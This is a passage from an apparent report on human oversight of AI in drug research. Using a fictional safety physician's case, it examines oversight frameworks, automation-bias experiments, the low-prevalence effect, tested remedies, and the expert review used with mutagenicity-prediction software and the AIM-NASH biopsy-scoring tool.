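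The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same reviewer. Sterz and colleagues ask whether a person is in a position to reduce risk, whereas Gaube and colleagues ask whether oversight actually reduces harm. A well-informed, well-rested expert could satisfy all four conditions and still miss most of a model's errors. A company should therefore use the conditions to design a reviewer's job, but not as proof that the review works.

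### Thirty drafts in three hours

Suppose a sponsor uses a language model to draft safety assessments of serious adverse events in a trial, and Dr Marsh, an experienced safety physician, approves them. At one o'clock Marsh receives thirty drafts, all due by four. That leaves six minutes for each, but reading a hospital record takes about twenty, so a full review would take about ten hours. Marsh can edit a draft or change its conclusion, but cannot postpone the deadline and must justify every change in writing.

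One draft attributes a participant's liver failure to high doses of paracetamol but omits that, according to the hospital record, the participant's liver values began to rise two days before the first dose. The draft reads well, and Marsh approves it as "unrelated to study drug". Marsh's electronic signature is valid under Part 11, and its stated meaning is "reviewed and approved".

| Condition | Does the arrangement meet it? | Why |
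|---|---|---|
| Tracking | No | The model's conclusion does not depend on whether the paracetamol or the liver damage came first |
| Tracing | Not through Marsh | Nobody told Marsh that the drafts can leave out important dates; the manager who chose the tool may know |
| Causal power | Partly | Marsh can change the conclusion but cannot hold the case back to investigate it |
| Epistemic access | No | Six minutes are not enough to read the record |
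| Self-control | Doubtful | Few people could concentrate equally well on all thirty drafts |
| Fitting intentions | Mostly | Marsh wants to protect participants, but every change costs time and needs a justification |
| Deliberate assignment | Yes | The sponsor gave the job to a qualified physician |
| Monitoring | No | The information is available, but Marsh has no time to find it |
| Intervention | Partly | Marsh has the authority and skill to intervene, but a proper investigation is not feasible |
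| Less harm | Unknown | Nobody has measured how many bad drafts Marsh corrects |

Causal power is the most debatable entry. Marsh could mark any doubtful event as "related", even if this annoyed the sponsor, and add further details later. The event would then go to regulators if the reaction were not already known. But this power is of little use because Marsh doesn't know which drafts are wrong. Marsh could only guess or mark all thirty as related, and marking them all would make the genuine warnings hard to find among the false ones.

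Marsh is probably not morally responsible for missing the dates under the definition that Sterz and colleagues use. But Marsh may well be responsible for signing thirty statements of review while knowing that there was no time to review thirty cases. The manager who set the deadline had more power over the risk and could easily have worked out that the time was too short. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment about a drone crash, overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than overseers who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Marsh might feel the same way, although feeling less responsible would not prove that Marsh was less responsible.

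A repair has to address the condition that fails. A button to pause the model would give Marsh more causal power but no more time to read. Limiting Marsh to nine drafts an afternoon would allow twenty minutes for each record. Sterz and colleagues also suggest letting reviewers judge a case before they see the system's output, but Marsh would then also need time to write down that first opinion.

### Green's case against oversight policies

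The sceptics think oversight policies normally produce arrangements like Marsh's. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that a person have discretion over the final decision, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight. Green found two flaws in these policies.

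The first flaw is that people mostly cannot perform the oversight that the policies require, according to the experiments Green reviews. Overseeing an algorithm may even be harder than doing the original task. An agency often buys an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to notice when the algorithm is wrong.

The other flaw follows from the first. When people wrongly assume that human review works, a bad algorithm looks safe enough to use. This assumption also shifts accountability from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the employees who operate it, a pattern related to what others call the moral crumple zone. After facial recognition software led the Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green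 argues that the people who decided to use such a system were the most responsible.

Green also finds a contradiction in how institutions defend these tools. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use a score unless it sometimes changes sentences, and if it does, the court has to ask whether it is good enough to do so. A sponsor would face the same problem if it told its managers that AI drafts saved hours of reading and told inspectors that its physicians assessed every case independently.

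Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is appropriate and trustworthy, and show by experiment that people can oversee it as planned. Green recommends quick tests with lay people to find problems, then tests with the professionals who will use the system, and continued monitoring afterwards. The agency would publish its justification, which the public would have to review and approve before the agency could use the algorithm.

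Meaningful oversight doesn't always require more human involvement. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm do most or all of the work. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from an algorithm only where research shows a benefit. Removing duplicate safety reports probably belongs in the first group. Judging whether a new drug caused a liver failure needs more discretion, so the sponsor would have to show that Marsh decides better with the drafts than without them.

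Green's critique concerns governments, and not all of it applies to medicines. Green argues that some police and court algorithms would be unjust even if they were accurate and well supervised, but few people would say this about a tool that assesses liver failures. Public approval would also be difficult to arrange for a company's confidential software, though a regulator or ethics committee could give approval instead. The demand for evidence applies easily to medicines. The FDA's draft only recommends testing the human and the AI system together, whereas under Green's proposal a sponsor could not start without the results.

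### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize the use of phrases such as "human in the loop" to put a system in the best possible light without disclosing its drawbacks. They call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing.

Wilson and colleagues trace the metaphor of a human "in the loop" to remotely operated machines. Sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back, and a person who can see the information and change the instructions is in the loop. They argue that decision systems lack this return path. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping them informed, so the phrase can suggest that a person has control when they only receive information. Wilson and colleagues accept that there is a loop when people's feedback trains a model, but they distinguish training a model from overseeing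 its decisions.

The claim that decision systems contain no loops is too sweeping. If Marsh marks an event as related, the sponsor may change the dose or stop the trial, which affects which events come in next. The proposed test is more useful than the history. Anyone who reads that a system has a human in the loop should ask whether the phrase refers to training or to decisions, what effect the human is supposed to have, and what evidence there is for that effect. Marsh's employer could answer that Marsh corrects bad drafts, but has no evidence of it. The paper reports no new data, so it does not show how common humanwashing is.

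### The value of someone to question

These criticisms mainly target the performance claim. Defenders of oversight can give up that claim and still rely on answerability, which requires a person who can be questioned.

Baum and colleagues describe the right to an answer as a power. When someone who holds it, such as an injured participant, asks for an answer, the responsible person is obliged to respond. The right remains even when nobody can reconstruct how the system reached its output. The responsible person can still justify the decision, excuse it, deny that it caused the harm, or apologise. A language model could produce the words of an apology, but the participant would have no reason to take those words as an acknowledgement from someone who had owed them care.

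Questions can also be useful before a decision takes effect. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) draws mainly on published literature to describe how oversight works in hospitals in England and Wales. Every admitted patient has a named responsible consultant, but much of the oversight happens in conversation. Senior doctors ask junior ones to explain their recommendations and say how certain they are, and teams meet to agree on treatment. However, hierarchy can discourage junior staff from mentioning relevant facts. The paper concerns clinical care and does not measure whether questioning improves decisions that involve AI. Still, it suggests that a sponsor could learn something by having a colleague ask Marsh to defend two or three of the thirty assessments before they went out.

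Marsh's case is hard for the defenders because the honest answer to "Why did you call this unrelated?" is "I had six minutes and the draft looked reasonable." That answer doesn't explain the liver failure to the participant, but it does give an inspector reason to question the manager who set the deadline. If the questioning stops at Marsh, the review has protected the people who designed it, as Green says such reviews do.

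Baum and colleagues offer the defenders' best theory, but it does not support stopping there. They acknowledge that a company can turn oversight into "theatre" by producing the right documents without controlling anything, and they hold that those in charge are obliged to postpone using a system that people cannot genuinely oversee. This is close to Green's position, but the emphasis differs. Green wants the institution to produce evidence before it uses the system, while Baum and colleagues also want a person to answer afterwards, even if the evidence was good and nobody was at fault. An inspector could ask for both the sponsor's test results and Marsh's reasons, and treat the six minutes as a finding against the sponsor.

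## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Dr Marsh is fictional, but researchers have given real doctors the test that Marsh's sponsor skipped. They show reviewers a mix of right and wrong AI answers and count how many of the wrong ones the reviewers miss. In several recent experiments, reviewers caught between a quarter and a half of the errors. Most of the reviewers were doctors working on clinical problems, so the results apply only indirectly to research.

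### Trials with wrong advice

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested how bad advice from a language model affects doctors' diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

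That average includes three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, it was about 28 points per case. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used it. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result does not depend on how often GPT-4o makes mistakes by itself. But every physician had access to AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

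Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians check drafts, a task closer to Marsh's. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to adequately address the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Four faulty drafts are too few to establish a general rate, but the physicians' confidence is worrying because they had just missed most of the errors.

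Omissions, such as the missing dates in Marsh's draft, are a particular concern. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper about automated checks on medical notes, also collects published figures for human reviewers. Biro and colleagues tested physicians, who caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of the factual errors. In another study, clinicians who, like Marsh, had the source document at hand found 50.4% of omissions. The paper treats that figure as an optimistic upper bound, and Marsh did not have time to read the source document.

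Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used mistakes an AI made on its own rather than planted ones. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answers of a language model that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

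When a physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. The citations seem to have made a large difference. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no cited source supported the AI's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the convincing citations were not assigned at random. Some questions may have been confusing enough both to make the sources look supportive and to leave the physicians unsure.

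The recent trials are consistent with older research. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. There was no real AI product, and hospitals would be unlikely to keep one that was wrong 30% of the time, so the experiment is better evidence that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists than of how large the effect is in practice.

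Bad advice can mislead people even when a human wrote it. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and other colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). If a sponsor had junior staff write its drafts instead of an AI, errors in those drafts might therefore still mislead reviewers.

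Review works much better when errors are easy to see. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, but a safety assessment can still read well with two dates missing.

### Why reviewers miss errors

**Anchoring.** People tend to give too much weight to the first answer they see. For numerical judgements, researchers can measure this as the weight of advice:

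weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are cancerous, the AI estimates 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means the pathologist adopted it completely.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to make this kind of estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's figure. Using a related statistical model, they found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier one. That much influence can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, and the experts became more accurate overall. But about 7% of the time, an expert who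 had been right alone accepted wrong guidance from the AI. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

**Fluent text.** A language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, so readers can't tell from the style that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* considers it plausible that fluency increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. The available evidence is indirect. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions an experiment in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work in which people with fluent AI assistance felt that they understood a great deal but learned the least. The citations that misled the dermatologists may have had a similar effect by making a wrong answer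 look researched.

Rosbach and colleagues limited the time experts had for half of the images. Under time pressure, the experts did not accept wrong guidance more often, but they relied more on the AI and made larger errors when they did go wrong. Other research is mixed, and in some experiments people relied on automation less when time was short. The problem can also occur without time pressure, as it did among the physicians in Pakistan, who had more than twelve minutes for each case.

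The number of decisions to review can matter as much as the deadline. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Having so little time gives reviewers a strong incentive to skim, and nobody had told these experts which answers most needed attention. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

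People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Psychologists have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches where about half of the images contained a target and searches where 1% to 30% did. In experiments of this kind, people can go from missing 10% of targets to missing 30% to 40% just because targets have become rarer.

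People start to demand more evidence before they report a target, but they do not become worse at telling targets from everything else. The average shift in this threshold was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. The true effect may be smaller, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a pattern that can result when journals favour striking results. Airport screeners and radiologists were not reliably less susceptible to the shift than novices.

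Reading a safety assessment differs from searching an X-ray, but experiments on checking a machine's output show something similar. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people checked boxes that a mock AI had drawn around letters in an image. As the AI became more accurate, people performed better overall but became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter, apparently because they had stopped looking carefully at what was inside.

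Adding more reviewers may not help when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label examples for training AI systems. In one experiment, 10% of the items were targets. Individuals missed more than half of these targets, and combining more people's judgements did not reduce the misses. If each person is more likely than not to overlook something, the majority will usually overlook it too. A sponsor that added a second physician to Marsh's queue would do better to investigate any case that either physician doubted than to investigate only when both objected.

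Experience offers some protection against wrong advice, but not enough to rely on. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment got more than half of the cases wrong. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those with more confidence in their own unaided estimates, but pathologists who were more confident while using the AI tended to rely on it more. A reviewer's reported confidence in an AI-assisted assessment therefore gives the sponsor little reassurance.

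### When the AI gets better

The low-prevalence effect has an awkward consequence for companies that improve their AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI processes 10,000 safety reports and makes an error in 2% of them, or 200. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so 80 pass. The company then buys a better AI that errs in only 0.2% of reports, or 20. Errors are now so rare that reviewers catch just 30% of them, and 14 pass. In general:

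errors that pass = reports × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The outcome is much better with the better AI, although the reviewers contribute much less. They correct one error for every 1,667 reports they read, compared with one for every 83 with the old AI. A manager who looked only at the catch rate would think that safety had got worse. Looking only at the errors that pass, the manager might not notice how little the reviewers now affect the result.

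Reviewers can also overturn correct outputs. Suppose that they wrongly change 1% of the reports that the AI got right.

| Reports, out of 10,000 (invented figures) | Old AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors before review | 200 | 20 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 120 | 6 |
| Errors that pass | 80 | 14 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers spoil | 98 | 100 |
| Total errors after review | 178 | 114 |

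Review reduces the total number of errors from 200 to 178 with the old AI, but raises it from 20 to 114 with the better one. Reviewers of the better AI would do net harm if they spoiled more than 6 of its 9,980 correct outputs.

The two kinds of error may not be equally serious. Changing a correct "unrelated" to "related" usually leads to a needless report to the regulator, while missing a real reaction could endanger other participants. A company could therefore reasonably keep reviewers who caused more errors than they corrected, if nearly all the new errors were on the cautious side. To know whether they were, it would need to count the two kinds separately.

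In experiments, people reject far more than 1% of correct outputs. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors but also disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They did not always act on their doubts, and they changed their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21%) than after seeing a correct rating (17%).

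The counts from the dermatology study show a similar pattern. The AI was right in 644 of 736 cases (87.5%), while physicians using it were right in 82.6%. When the AI was wrong, physicians still gave the right final answer in 31 of 92 cases. But they gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases in which the AI was right, mostly because they kept their own wrong answer. These physicians therefore lost more correct answers by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice.

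The AI may have had an unfair advantage because the questions came from published tests it could have seen in training. Chanda and colleagues found that, on newer questions requiring a written answer, the system was right only 62% of the time when it used Llama 4, the model family that produced the answers the physicians saw. Comparing the physicians with the AI on those questions might have given a different result.

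In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial, according to *AI Consilium*, access to GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform the model alone.

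Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) had already found this pattern in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Much of that evidence predates current models, so it is a poor guide to how good AI is now. But if AI has since overtaken people at more tasks, there are now more tasks at which the combination tends to do worse than the AI alone.

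These comparisons use average accuracy, but a reviewer who lowers the average might still be the only one to notice a new kind of failure, such as the one at the packaging site whose deviations the AI never rated as high-risk. Experiments with a few cases per person would rarely detect that benefit.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance but does not prevent it. The dermatologists had all recorded an answer first, and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the AI disagreed. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Physicians in both arrangements did better than those with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

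A more certain benefit of this method is that it leaves a record. If Marsh wrote down a judgement before opening each draft, the sponsor could count how often the draft changed Marsh's mind and assess whether those changes were for the better. With only the final signature, the sponsor cannot tell whether Marsh agreed with the draft or deferred to it.

Software can force reviewers to reflect before they approve something, for instance by asking for a reason. The dermatologists had to do something similar, rating whether each cited source supported the AI's answer before giving their own final answer. Many still followed wrong answers that seemed well supported. The ratings may have helped somewhat, but there was no comparison group that skipped them, so we can't tell.

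Slowing people down has produced mixed results in visual search. Another approach is to change the question. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe experiments in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. This eliminated the low-prevalence effect, but people picked something in every image. The effect returned when researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. Asking Marsh to name the weakest statement in each draft might direct attention to the right place, but Marsh would still have to decide whether that statement was wrong.

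**Explanations.** The format of an AI's explanation can affect whether reviewers catch its mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats in an experiment with US radiologists. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a news report on the experiment, 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments of real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy the most. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

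This is probably because a reader can check individual steps, whereas a list of alternatives mainly gives an impression of thoroughness. *Trusting the Tool* cites consistent research, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. Explanations can also increase over-reliance. Linking each statement in a draft to the relevant page of the hospital record would let Marsh check the statements easily, but no link would point to the dates that the draft left out.

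**Displayed uncertainty.** Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. All evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

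This is among the best evidence for any remedy, because the trial was randomised and the wrong advice came from a language model. The true benefit could still be small, and the trial does not show which cues helped. The method also depends on the other models detecting the error. If all three missed the order of events in the liver failure case, Marsh would see a green light and might read even less carefully.

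**Seeded errors.** A company can plant known errors among the real cases, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of luggage. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 students searched for rare letters among similar ones. Adding trials with a known target, and giving feedback after each, raised the share of ordinary targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. A follow-up experiment suggested that the students improved because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback.

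The benefit did not extend to a different target that never appeared in the planted trials. A sponsor that planted only drafts with invented laboratory values might therefore not help Marsh notice missing dates. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in studies where participants learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Telling Marsh after every sound draft that approval was correct could have the same effect. Planted cases would also take time that Marsh does not have, although the sponsor could still use them to measure how well the review catches errors.

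**Training and warnings.** The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still lost 14 points when given wrong advice. The training was not enough, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made people less likely to acquire an AI's bias, but the participants were non-experts performing a simulated medical task. Adding a warning takes little effort, so a company might as well include one, but it should not count the warning as a safeguard without testing it on its own reviewers.

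None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether a remedy still works after months of routine use. People may learn to ignore a traffic light that is nearly always green, or write a careless first judgement because they know the AI's answer is coming.

### From the clinic to research

No published experiment appears to have given safety physicians deliberately wrong causality assessments in a drug trial and counted how many they corrected. Research tools already in use provide some evidence about other tasks, but the experiments on automation bias come almost entirely from clinical care or laboratories. Those settings differ from regulated research in several ways that affect how well the results would transfer.

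In principle, research reviewers often have more time than physicians in experiments, who get a few minutes and a written summary. The usual reporting deadlines give a sponsor at least a week, during which it can ask the hospital for more information. But a reviewer can't always spend that much time on one report, as Marsh's thirty drafts show.

Documentation could make reviewers more or less likely to catch an AI's mistakes. Trials keep source records, written reasons and audit trails, so a research reviewer can often check a statement that a clinician in a hurry would have to take on trust. But the records can be long, and it is hard to check a statement against a two-hundred-page hospital record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

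The experiments also contained many more errors than most companies would tolerate. The AI gave wrong advice in half of the cases in Pakistan and in more than a fifth of the drafts that Biro and colleagues used. If research tools make fewer errors, the low-prevalence effect suggests that reviewers would catch a smaller share of them. On the other hand, participants in the experiments did not have to answer to an inspector. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Reviewers who expect an inspector to question them may therefore do better than these experiments suggest.

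Treating real patients may already make some difference to how much physicians rely on AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in ordinary care in which physicians' notes were practically indistinguishable whether or not they had a chatbot's assessment. The physicians were apparently not copying the AI. However, the comparison did not test how they would have responded to a seriously wrong assessment, so it is only weak evidence that they would have caught one.

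A clinician who accepts a wrong answer from an AI may harm one patient, while a researcher who does so repeatedly can distort a whole study. Suppose an AI overestimates the share of cancerous cells by ten percentage points on every slide in a trial, and the pathologists give its figure a weight of 0.5. Their readings will be about five points too high on average, even if no single reading looks wrong. Adding more slides or pathologists would make the average more precise but would not remove the error, because the AI would bias all the readings in the same direction. If the overestimate affected one treatment group more than the other, it could make a drug look better or worse than it is. To detect the error, the sponsor would need some readings from pathologists who had not seen the AI's figures.

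## How has human review worked in real research tasks?

People already review software output in several research tasks. Researchers have measured how reviewers and software perform together in two of them, scoring liver biopsies and finding patients for trials. For the others, the evidence covers either the software alone or the mistakes reviewers make, and for the newest uses it is mostly anecdotal.

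### Predicting which impurities damage DNA

Making a drug leaves traces of other chemicals in it. Some of these may be mutagenic, meaning they can damage DNA and might therefore cause cancer. The standard laboratory check is the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a chemical and looks for mutations. Testing every actual or possible impurity would be slow, so ICH's M7 guideline allows companies to start with software that predicts the result of an Ames test from a chemical's structure.

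To predict whether an impurity is mutagenic, a company uses two programs. One applies rules based on expert knowledge, and the other is a statistical model built from past test results. Both look for structural alerts, which are parts of a molecule associated with mutagenicity. Lhasa Limited's *ICH M7 Expert Review Workshop Webinar Presentation Slides* (2023) describe how the company acts on the predictions. If both are negative, it treats the impurity as non-mutagenic. If both are positive, it can run an Ames test, limit the impurity to a very low dose, or argue that the manufacturing process removes it. Sometimes the programs disagree or cannot make a prediction, often because the molecule is unlike anything in their data.

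The expert reviewer sees the predictions, the alerts behind them and similar chemicals with known test results, and may overturn a prediction in either direction. Lhasa Limited, which makes this kind of software, calls expert review essential for every impurity. Under the M7 guideline, which is less strict, expert review may support the analysis, especially when the results are inconclusive. The drug company submits the conclusion to the regulator and is responsible for it. M7 does not assign the decision to a specific role, such as the study director.

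These experts change many predictions. In a study that Lhasa Limited summarises, reviewers resolved 91% of the equivocal predictions, downgraded 24% of predictions from positive and upgraded 4.6% from negative. One of the most common reasons was that the alert had different chemical surroundings in the impurity than in the molecules on which the prediction was based. The software's confidence score was a good indicator of which predictions the experts would change, so a company could reasonably give experts more time to review low-confidence predictions.

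When experts changed a prediction, they usually made the impurity look safer. Lhasa Limited considers this consistent with using two programs, which together catch more mutagens but also raise more false alarms. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how often the experts' changes were correct. Checking that would require Ames tests on the impurities the experts had cleared, and a company has little reason to test a chemical it has already argued is harmless.

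The FDA has found faults in some of these arguments. If an impurity shares its only alert with the drug, and the drug has tested negative, M7 lets the company treat the impurity as non-mutagenic. FDA's *Protecting Public Health Using Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationships and Expert Knowledge*, a 2024 poster by agency scientists, describes 109 cases sent to the agency's computational toxicology service, 14 of which used this kind of argument. Common faults were that the two molecules were not similar enough, that the drug's test data were weak or missing, and that the drug had tested positive.

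One example on the poster shows how a reviewer can go wrong by clearing an impurity just because its alert matches the drug's. Both molecules contained an aromatic amine, a group of atoms that the body can convert into a form that damages DNA. In the drug, bulky neighbouring atoms may have prevented that conversion, which would explain its negative Ames test. The impurity had no such protection, so the drug's result was not good evidence that the impurity was safe.

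The poster doesn't report how many of the 14 arguments were faulty, but it does show the value of a second reviewer from a different organization. The FDA's service ran its own predictions with three commercial programs and could compare them with the company's reasoning. Even a sound review can become outdated, because software makers release new versions about once a year and a drug typically takes six or seven years to develop. A chemical that both programs cleared at the start may raise an alert by the time the company applies for approval.

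### Scoring liver biopsies

AIM-NASH is an AI tool that scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a serious form of fatty liver disease formerly called NASH. The scores help determine who may enter a trial and whether the drug has worked. The EMA's medicines committee adopted a favourable opinion on the tool in February 2025. The FDA followed in December and described AIM-NASH as the first AI drug development tool it had qualified. Qualification means that sponsors can use a tool for a stated purpose without justifying the method again in every trial.

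AIM-NASH rates fat and inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooning (swelling of damaged liver cells) from 0 to 2, and fibrosis (scarring) from 0 to 4. Trials have generally used two expert readers, with a third to settle disagreements. According to EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), AIM-NASH and a single pathologist can replace that panel.

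The pathologist first checks that the sample is good enough to score and looks for signs of other disease. They then see the slide, the tool's scores and, if they want, coloured overlays marking the features the tool found. The pathologist accepts or rejects each of the tool's four scores. But in the workflow the EMA reviewed, the pathologist records agreement if their own score is within one point of the tool's. If the scores differ by two points, the slide goes to a second pathologist. If the two pathologists cannot agree, the first pathologist's score is final.

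PathAI, the company behind the tool, tested this workflow on 1,501 biopsies from three completed trials. A panel of experts supplied the reference scores. Eight other pathologists scored the slides unaided, with at least three of them reading each slide, and six experts reviewed the tool's scores. PathAI measured agreement with the panel by weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

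A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A two-point difference counts twice as much as a one-point difference.

| Agreement with the expert panel (weighted kappa) | Pathologists alone | AI alone | Pathologist reviewing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
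| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

Pathologists agreed with the panel much more closely with the tool than without it on inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which experts differ most, and about equally well on the others. Pulaski, Harrison, Mehta and colleagues published the same overall finding in *Nature Medicine*.

The table also shows that the review raised agreement by only 0.017 for fibrosis and by no more than 0.003 for any other feature. The fibrosis gain may come partly from slides that the pathologists set aside as unscorable. Such small gains are unsurprising under the two-point rule. Depending on the feature, pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases and by two points in less than 2%, so the tool's score stood in nearly all the cases where they disagreed.

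A one-point difference between the tool's score and the pathologist's can change whether a participant counts as having responded to the drug. In one of the trials EMA discusses, an improvement of a single fibrosis stage could be enough. If the tool scores a follow-up biopsy as stage 2 and the pathologist thinks it is stage 3, the participant may count as having responded even though the pathologist saw no improvement.

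There is a good argument for the rule, since pathologists who could freely change every score by one point would bring back much of the inconsistency that the tool was meant to remove. On another set of slides, two unaided pathologists gave the same score only 45% to 70% of the time, depending on the feature. The tool gave the same score 93% to 96% of the time when the same slide was scanned again on another day, and 85% to 91% when different sites scanned it. But the rule also limits what the pathologist can fairly answer for, because in a trial that uses it, a pathologist cannot correct a one-point error and so has a reasonable excuse for leaving it in place. The notice from FDA (2025) describes pathologists as "fully responsible for final interpretation" and does not mention the two-point rule.

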